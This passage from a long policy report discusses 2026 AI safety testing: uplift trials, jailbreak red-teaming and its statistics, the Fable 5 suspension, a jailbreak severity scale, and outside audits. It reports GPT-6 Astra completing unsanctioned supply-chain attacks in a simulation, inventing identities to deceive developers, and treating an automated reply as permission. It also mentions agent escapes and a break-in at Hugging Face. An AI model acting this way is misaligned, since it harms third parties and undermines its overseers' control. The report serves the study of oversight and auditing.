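The delay matters because the newer models may help more. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth co-author, examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. At one planning step that needed no laboratory work, only about half as many participants had a workable plan as the trial had counted, often because a model had advised them badly. This counts against the view, which some had taken from the trial, that hands-on skill is the main barrier for novices.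 Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. That is plausible, but better advice does not guarantee better laboratory work, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to be public yet.

Some designs are quicker. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same piece of AI training software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A developer could repeat this design for each new model. It measures only the improvement over the older model, though, so a series of small improvements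 could add up to a large one that no single trial would show.

### Could a law require trials before release?

Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor the US state laws require uplift studies, but a stricter law could require a trial before every release. A researcher from the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), considers this infeasible because developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year, most of it spent on preparation.

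Money is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 280 people in each group would cost about $7 million, which is little for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training a model. It would probably cost less, since most of the expenses are fixed and adding another model to an existing trial is easy.

The co-author proposes a separate series of large trials, perhaps two a year, that test several models together and show how well the quicker tests predict real help. In the meantime, developers would release models based on the quicker tests and tighten safeguards if a trial gave bad results. This works only if the developer can still change the safeguards, which it can't do with an open-weight model because anyone can download and keep the parameters.

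The case for a trial before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models, and at least one developer has run one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a trial that compared its open-weight model Beam with Kimi K3 on written plans. The sample was tiny and included an outlier, and nobody checked the plans in a laboratory.

A law that required only "an uplift trial" would encourage trials of this size. With 20 people in each group and a success rate of 6.6% without AI, a trial would detect a doubling of that rate only about 4% of the time. The developer could then truthfully report that it had found no significant uplift. A useful rule would have to state the smallest effect a trial must be able to detect, and require the developer to publish the confidence interval as well as whether the result was significant.

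Ethics would limit such trials even with unlimited time and money. Researchers can't teach volunteers to make a weapon, and they can't recruit people who want one. Hong and colleagues had approval from an ethics board, and their tasks used unrelated, harmless materials so that the steps did not add up to anything dangerous. As a result, participants did not have to combine the steps, obtain the supplies or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. Trials with trained scientists would cover a more serious threat, but experts are harder to recruit and the research needs closer oversight.

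Publication carries risks too. An advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts had to approve the release of the laboratory results. AISI does not let Hackenburg and colleagues share most of their transcripts, partly because the transcripts contain personal data and partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their effect on the listener to train a more persuasive model.

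## Adversarial testing

The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial used models with the safety classifiers switched off. Ordinary customers use models with the safeguards on, so the amount of dangerous help they can get also depends on how hard those safeguards are to defeat. Adversarial testers find this out by attacking the safeguards, mostly by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around them. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests.

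### From attack to retest

AISI's test of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went through all the usual stages, although the last one failed.

Testers begin by choosing a target, because safeguards come in layers. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and they usually add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block suspicious ones. They may also review past conversations and ban accounts. Testing the model alone doesn't show whether a classifier would have stopped the attack. Testers also can't learn from one-off questions how the model behaves during a long task with tools. AISI attacked the safeguards meant for public use of GPT-5.5.

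The choice of attackers matters just as much. A virologist can judge whether an answer about viruses would work, while a security specialist is usually better at getting past the filters. Crowds bring more variety, which is why AISI has used data from a public competition. Other models can make far more attempts than people. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics chip time, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

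The Decoder reports that AISI's own experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Tests vary in how much access the attackers get as well as how much time, including whether they know how the safeguards work and whether the developer bans their accounts when it catches them. Real attackers usually know less than official testers, but they can keep trying for months.

AISI tested the jailbreak on malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak drew out prohibited content on all of them, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. Because the attack succeeded every time, the developer's choice of requests leaves little doubt about the result. That choice would have mattered a great deal if the attack had failed.

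OpenAI then made several updates to its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying how effective the final version was. Outsiders therefore had no independent evidence that the updates had fixed the weakness.

A model can also pass a retest and still be vulnerable to similar attacks. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked these attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Testers need to try new attacks on the repaired version to find out whether the repair blocks more than the reported attack.

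### What a search that finds nothing can prove

A red team that finds no jailbreak can't rule one out, but it can use the number of attempts to put an upper bound on how often similar requests would succeed. Suppose the team sends Heron 3,000 harmful requests and Heron refuses them all. If the requests are independent and each has a chance *p* of getting a harmful answer, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^3,000.

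The upper limit for *p* at 95% confidence is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Here it is almost exactly 0.1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer without the algebra. When *n* independent tries produce no failures, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. (The confidence intervals for AISI's cyber tests were slightly wider because they allowed for error in both directions.)

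A failure rate of 0.1% would mean up to 1,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests. To lower the limit to 10 in a million, the red team would need 300,000 tries without a failure.

Even the limit of 0.1% is too low if the requests resemble one another. Suppose the 3,000 requests consist of 100 ideas, each reworded 30 times, and rewordings of the same idea nearly always succeed or fail together. The team has then in effect tested closer to 100 cases than 3,000, and the rule of three gives a limit of about 3%.

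Attackers who adapt break the assumption of independence more severely. When a request fails, they change it and learn from the result, so their chance of success can rise over successive attempts. Once they find a universal jailbreak, they can use it for every later request and share it with others. Heron might refuse almost every harmful request from people who don't know the jailbreak and answer almost every one from people who do. The number of harmful answers in a million requests would then depend mainly on how far the jailbreak had spread, which the 3,000 refusals don't measure.

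The rule of three is still useful for accidents and casual misuse if the test requests resemble real ones. For determined attackers, it makes more sense to measure how much work a successful attack takes.

### Effort as a measure of strength

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. A pass-or-fail test would therefore give every system the same result, but the effort needed to break them differs greatly. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second required a new attack and more than seven hours of expert work. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

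This is roughly a 40-fold increase in effort, but each time seems to describe a single successful search, and luck affects how long a search takes. If an expert had the same chance of success in every hour, a single success after seven hours would be compatible with a true average of about 2 to 276 hours, and search times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more just under 5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, since the second attack had to be invented, but the factor of 40 is very rough.

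It also applies only to biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended areas. AISI often finds it much easier to jailbreak a model on other subjects, and models answer some malicious requests without a jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives this as a reason why a model that looks robust in its system card can embarrass its developer soon after release. The talk also describes large differences between companies, with some recent models taking about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

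More capable models aren't necessarily better protected. In data from the public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI thinks a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much the developer invests in it. Open-weight models are especially hard to protect, because users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off the classifiers.

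Safeguards that eventually fail can still be useful. AISI argues that they can delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare. An attack that takes many hours also gives the developer more chances to notice failed attempts and ban the account.

But the number of expert hours can overstate this protection if software can do the experts' work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Measures of effort should therefore include money and computing time as well as expert hours. These can't simply be added together, since OpenAI's enormous automated search did not make GPT-5.6 safe from AISI's experts.

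### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted partners. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had attacked Fable's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). They had found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned that narrow jailbreaks probably couldn't be prevented and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

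Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon notified Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive then mentioned the discovery on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department prohibited Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable without government approval. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone. The department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable became available again the next day.

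Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon's method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The 12 June statement had mentioned only that the model identified known, minor vulnerabilities.

The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that the model had done the sort of work that defenders need from it (Kahn, 2026, *'Fix this code'*). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to withdraw the controls.

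Officials maintained that the method unlocked dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other models to be national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). This is a reason to take any flaw in Fable's safeguards more seriously than the same flaw in a weaker model's, since an attacker might use it to access more dangerous capabilities. But it doesn't show that Amazon's method gave such access, and the government's letter to Anthropic gave no details of the threat.

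The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the method achieved, but most of it comes from Anthropic or a reviewer the company chose. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The government's reasons for acting so drastically are less clear. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access, and accused the company of a "lack of seriousness". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a similar accusation from a senior official. Officials say they spent hours that Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic describes a 1 p.m. call in which the company got 90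 minutes to comply and no details of the threat.

Other worries may have contributed to the suspension, so it can't be treated simply as the government's judgment of one jailbreak. Fortune (2026) cites a report that the government suspected Chinese access to Mythos, though it was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic says the White House never raised the subject. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

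Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Moussouris had argued that the weakness could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model less useful to defenders. The outcome partly supports her argument, since the classifier hinders honest users, and its high success rate against one known technique doesn't show how well it will work against attackers who adapt to it.

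Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the process as two weeks of work to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick, in his letter to the company, reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for its current and future models.

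Amazon took at most two days to find a narrow jailbreak, which is compatible with the testers' report that they had found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing. Anthropic didn't disclose in its statement how many narrow jailbreaks the testers had found before launch, how serious they were or which ones the company had decided to tolerate. Officials who read only that statement would not have known whether Amazon's discovery was a surprise.

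Even the result on universal jailbreaks is weaker than it sounds. Suppose testers spent 3,000 hours looking for one without success, and each hour had the same chance of finding one. By the rule of three, the average search could still be as short as 1,000 hours. At that rate, if 1,000 equally skilled people tried for an hour each, at least one would succeed with 63% probability. Anthropic describes Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

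### How bad is a jailbreak?

Developers and governments had no agreed way to grade Amazon's discovery, or even to decide what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a different jailbreak shortly after Fable's launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real one.

In July Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, on which it is working with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has five levels, from "informational" to "critical", and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores:

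- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- ease of weaponisation, or how little work it takes to turn the method into a real attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the method

The developer adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which it may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is informational and the other scores don't count.

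If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's discovery provided little or no capability gain and would be at or near the bottom of the scale. An official who rejected that comparison would grade the discovery higher. The scale would have focused the argument on a question both sides could test, though it wouldn't have settled the argument.

Grading jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools can understate the overall risk. Anthropic gives the example of a model jailbroken to find Log4Shell, a famous software flaw. The jailbreak would have been graded serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but only informational today, even though the model does the same thing. This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But if several companies release powerful models with weak safeguards, each can cite the others' models to give its own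 jailbreaks a low grade, while the total danger grows.

Bounty programmes reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, so the search can continue after release. Anthropic has opened one for Fable on HackerOne, where researchers can submit suspected cyber jailbreaks. These programmes can attract people the developer would never have thought to hire. However, a lack of reports is weak evidence that few weaknesses remain unless the developer also publishes how many people took part, how long they spent and what reward they could expect.

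### What a record should contain

To meet the EU's duty to conduct and document adversarial testing, Heron's developer might write, "Internal and external experts carried out extensive red-teaming and found no critical vulnerabilities." This sentence documents a test, but it would be equally true whether two people had spent an afternoon on it or fifty people had spent a year.

In a more useful record, the developer might report that six security specialists spent 240 hours attacking the release version of Heron with all its safeguards on. They found two universal jailbreaks, the first after 9 hours and the second after 31. The developer fixed both, and three new testers then found another after 80 hours. This record sounds much worse than the vague one, so the developer has a reason to publish the vague one instead. If a law accepts either, the public may be reassured without learning what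 the tests found.

To judge the effort behind a result, a reader needs to know at least the following:

- Target: which version of the model and safeguards the testers attacked, and whether customers get the same one.
- Attackers: how many there were, what skills they had and what they gained by succeeding.
- Budget: how many hours, attempts and how much computing time they used, what they knew about the safeguards, and why they stopped.
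- Requests: who chose them and how the results differed between topics.
- Grading: what counted as a failure and who decided.
- Findings: every jailbreak, with its severity and the effort it took, including those that the developer left open.
- Repair and retest: what the developer changed, whether new attacks worked on the final version, and how many more harmless requests it now blocks.

The choice of attacks can make an adversarial test misleading. In November AISI published a case study of how this can happen in tests of monitors, the systems that watch AI models for misbehaviour. A developer that tests only the attacks its safeguards already handle will get an excellent result, and a long list of failed attempts may hide that they were all of one kind.

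Publishing a complete record of adversarial testing would help attackers. AISI's reports show that a public summary can state how much effort the testing took and what it found without revealing the methods. The AI Office could receive the remaining details in confidence, and would need them to judge the quality of the attacks.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act could weaken the constraints on AI agents by relying on developers' discretion and involving industry in setting standards. This could easily happen in adversarial testing, where developers can decide how hard to look for problems. But if the law listed compulsory attacks, developers would tailor their models to the list, as they would to any fixed test.

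A regulator would do better to specify what testers record and let them choose the attacks. It could also make the developer say in advance how much effort its safeguards should withstand. If Heron's developer claims that an expert would need 100 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, its testers would have to search for about 300 hours without finding one to support that claim with 95% confidence. Even that figure assumes that the testers are as good as the attackers and that their chance of success stays the same from hour to hour.

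## Testing and auditing by outsiders

Heron's developer might claim that an expert would need 100 hours to break the model's safeguards. But the developer would have chosen the testers, the version they attacked and when they stopped, and it wants to sell the model. An outside check is useful to the extent that it takes some of these choices away from the developer.

### What an outside check adds

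The simplest check is replication, in which an outsider repeats the fifty-program hacking test on the same model. If Heron breaks into about 31 programs again, the developer probably didn't miscount or exaggerate. But replication also repeats any flaws in the original test. If the developer gave Heron poor tools and the outsider uses the same ones, both results will be too low.

Outsiders who use different methods can find such flaws. If a security company writes fifty new programs of similar difficulty, builds better tools and counts 42 break-ins, the developer's elicitation was probably weak. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators' specialised knowledge also helps them think of new ways to probe a model.

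Outsiders may also have less to gain from a reassuring answer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company's safety team can face pressure to narrow its work or approve a model early to meet a launch date. They cite Boeing's 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting companies certify themselves. They also report that AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that sell or carry out assessments, so they have an interest too, but the fixes are evidence that outside tests can lead developers to change a model before release.

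### Testing the model or checking the company

An external evaluation tests the model, while an audit checks whether the company did what it said. An evaluator of Heron would try to make it break into computers. An auditor could work entirely from records, without touching the model. The auditor would check whether the developer set its threshold of 25 break-ins before it saw the result of 31, whether it tested the version it later released, who approved the release, and whether anyone objected.

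A developer with a dangerous model could pass an audit if it had promised very little and kept its promises. A careless company could fail one even though its model is harmless for now.

Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, for outside work that uses confidential information to verify a company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage was one of the first audits at the lowest level.

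Labelling the level should help with a problem that financial auditors have never solved. The public tends to believe that a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors claim much less.

### What evaluators get to see

Outsiders need the right access to examine a model properly. They can use the parameters to look inside the network for signs that the model has detected a test, even if its output doesn't mention one. They can use its full reasoning to see how it interpreted the task. They also need a version with the safeguards off, because otherwise a failed attack may only show that a filter worked. They need enough time before release for their findings to affect the release, and freedom to publish what they find.

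Few evaluators had all of this in December 2025, when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field. Most could only send prompts and read the answers, as any customer can. A few projects with government institutes had tested deeper access, including access to models' reasoning and internal documents. Access to the inside of the network remained very limited. The contracts were usually confidential, and some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, so readers could not ask those evaluators what they had been able to check.

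Most assessments also examined a model at only one point in time. Developers often updated their models without letting evaluators test the new version, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

### Which arrangements are binding

AISI and CAISI test models by agreement with developers. They have published joint pre-release evaluations since 2024, and AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 under its collaboration with Anthropic. As public bodies, they don't depend on developers for money, but they need their permission to test an unreleased model.

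In 2026 it became harder to tell whether the US arrangement was voluntary. Forkast reports that the government cleared GPT-5.6 for release on 26 June under a "voluntary framework" that "mandates" early access for testing. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable were still in force that day, so OpenAI had a good reason to cooperate whether or not the law required it.

METR, Apollo and Irregular work under agreements with individual developers. These agreements can bind both sides, but no general law requires developers to sign them. Some contracts forbid evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Reuters reporters saw one such contract.

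The EU's Code of Practice goes further for developers that sign it. They must have qualified independent evaluators test each systemic risk, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The exception for failed searches is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the duty most where expertise is hardest to find. After release, as CSET explains, developers must also take account of what they learn from monitoring, including independent experts' evaluations where the Code requires them. The AI Act itself doesn't oblige developers to hire outsiders, though the AI Office can evaluate models itself.

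Illinois has the strongest requirement for outside audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have proven expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, according to the National Law Review. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether the developer substantially complies with the law. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send both to the state. A developer that fails to get an audit faces the law's usual penalties.

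But Illinois requires an audit of the company, and the auditor doesn't have to test the model. If Heron's developer promised in its safety framework to test for hacking "where appropriate", an auditor would struggle to find a violation.

California considered a similar duty in a July 2025 draft of SB 53, which would have required annual audits from 2030. According to a California Assembly analysis, the 2030 start date was meant to give a young industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, warns that without robust outside verification the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

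In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 establishes how outside verification organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency. An earlier version of the legislation, described in a July analysis by the California Assembly, would also have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. Neither bill appears to require developers to hire outside auditors, and SB 53 also leaves this optional.

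The White House Accord of 29 September covers more of the leading companies, but it is voluntary. Its six signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, NPR reports. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an evaluator to test its model, without ever letting an auditor check whether it follows its own rules.

| Arrangement | What outsiders check | Who chooses them | Is it binding? |
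|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI | Models, often before release | Governments, with the developer's agreement | No |
| Private evaluators | Mostly models | Developer | Only under the contract |
| EU Code of Practice | Models, for each systemic risk, with exceptions | Developer | Developers may decline to sign, but must still comply with the Act |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The company's compliance and internal controls | Developer, within rules on independence | Yes |
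| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Compliance with state law | Whoever wants an audit | Standards for auditors; apparently no duty to hire one |
| Embedded evaluators | Models, training and internal practice | Developer | The pledges are not; the contracts are |
| White House Accord | Safety practices | Developer | No |

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Such "embedded evaluators" could watch training, talk to staff and examine how a company builds and uses its models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* suggests this could help them tell whether a troubling incident was an isolated failure or part of a wider problem, which is hard to learn from a finished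 model.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By mid-October, Anthropic had also given a six-person METR team employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

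OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to check four claims:

- Training did not reward the models for subverting their developer's control.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

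This work is partly an evaluation and partly an audit, because Apollo can run its own tests and also see training data, past results and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI offers evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. An evaluator with a list of approved resources is less likely than an employee to come across a problem that nobody thought to include in the scope.

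The right to publish was more contentious than access. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. They feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted in some of its talks. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

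Apollo's terms are a compromise under which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, so readers would know that evidence was missing but not what it was.

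These terms also depend on employees being willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less from interviews if staff believe they could lose their jobs for talking.

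### An outside test that changed the picture

OpenAI's own tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its assignment, an improvement listed in the system card. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to take destructive actions in browsing and office work. But AISI tested Astra before release and found a setting in which it behaved worse than Sol.

AISI gave the models a security exercise in a simulated environment, with simulated internet targets outside the permitted scope, and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. It then watched for whether they would, without being asked, carry out a supply-chain attack by planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply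 chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). During these attacks, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

The difference between Astra and Sol is unlikely to be due to chance. If AISI ran both models equally often, the smallest number of runs that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Even with so few runs, a gap at least this large would occur only about 0.6% of the time if the models were equally likely to attack (Fisher's exact test).

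Some of the gap could reflect skill, though, because the headline figures count completed attacks and a weaker model might try one and fail. But AISI says that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in general more often than the older models, which suggests that skill doesn't explain the whole gap.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, so the 29.2% partly measures how Astra handles an unhelpful supervisor. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

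A simulation can show that a model will do something under known conditions, and it lets testers compare models or change one instruction without putting anyone at risk. It can't measure how often such attacks happen in real use. Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation, which AISI calls the main limitation of its results. The public version also has safeguards designed to block this behaviour. From the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concludes only that it is "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation. The same difficulty applies to Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network, where the models' safeguards were also off, as Help Net Security notes.

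OpenAI's results and AISI's can both be right. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security vendor Socket, argues that OpenAI's findings support the view that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, but don't establish that it will respect limits everywhere. An exact replication of OpenAI's tests would probably have produced the same favorable results. AISI learned something new because it used a different test, which drew on what had gone wrong in earlier incidents. That method can't anticipate failures that no earlier model has shown, and AISI describes finding those as an urgent and open problem.

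AISI published the finding on 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release began. Even when a model is tested before release, customers may start using it before they hear the results.

### Objections to relying on outsiders

There may not be enough qualified people to do outside audits. Commenting on METR's team at Anthropic, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had asked for. Krell would also rather have it than not, but he wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capabilities. Six people can establish that a problem exists, but they can't rule out problems in the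 parts they never examined.

So few people work in this field that they often move between outside groups, AI companies and government. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California agency that receives incident reports. These moves help explain why Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, but they don't show that the report is biased. Waiting periods would leave even fewer people available in the short term, as would barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, an idea that Reuters says the companies discussed.

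A legal duty could help by creating steady demand for auditors, and Illinois has given the industry until 2028 to prepare. If the supply of qualified auditors doesn't grow by then, developers may have to choose between a few overworked specialists and large firms that know little about frontier models.

Auditors can become financially dependent on the companies they audit, a familiar problem in accounting. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. Frontier AI has only a few large clients. Evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their work, which, according to Dave and colleagues, cover access, pay that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use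 their own funding.

Outside funding removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on developers, because a developer can still refuse future access to an evaluator that embarrassed it. AISI is in this position even though taxpayers fund it. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be mostly private and publicly supervised, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models. Supervision would do more good if it gave auditors a right of access, or at least stopped companies from choosing their own auditors.

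Outside testing also creates security risks, since it puts models without safeguards on someone else's computers. In the AISI exercise where some models acted against real targets, seven models made 122 attempts, all with their classifiers switched off. OpenAI reports that two of the 19 events involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. Developers can fairly ask outsiders for strong security before handing over such a model, but keeping the tests in-house would not remove the risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own evaluations, and METR and Redwood Research then investigated the incident.

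Evaluators also rarely get much time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and METR had ten working days with Opus 5.5. That can be enough to find a serious problem, since AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, but Apollo's four months inside OpenAI should allow a much more thorough search. However, OpenAI's first embedded assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use. Evaluators with only days of access will still mostly handle questions such as how much Astra could help a novice in a laboratory.

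## Incident reports as data

Outside evaluators often have only days with a model, while customers may use it for months. Incident reports can therefore reveal failures that no tester thought to look for, but they are much worse at showing how often a model fails. Between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of AI agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* An executive at the security company Mitiga, who wrote the article, counts over 80. Many of the developers' researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes over the summer, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

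### How events drop out of the record

Other people can learn from an event only if someone detects it, recognises it as reportable, reports it, investigates it and shares the findings, and some events are lost at every stage.

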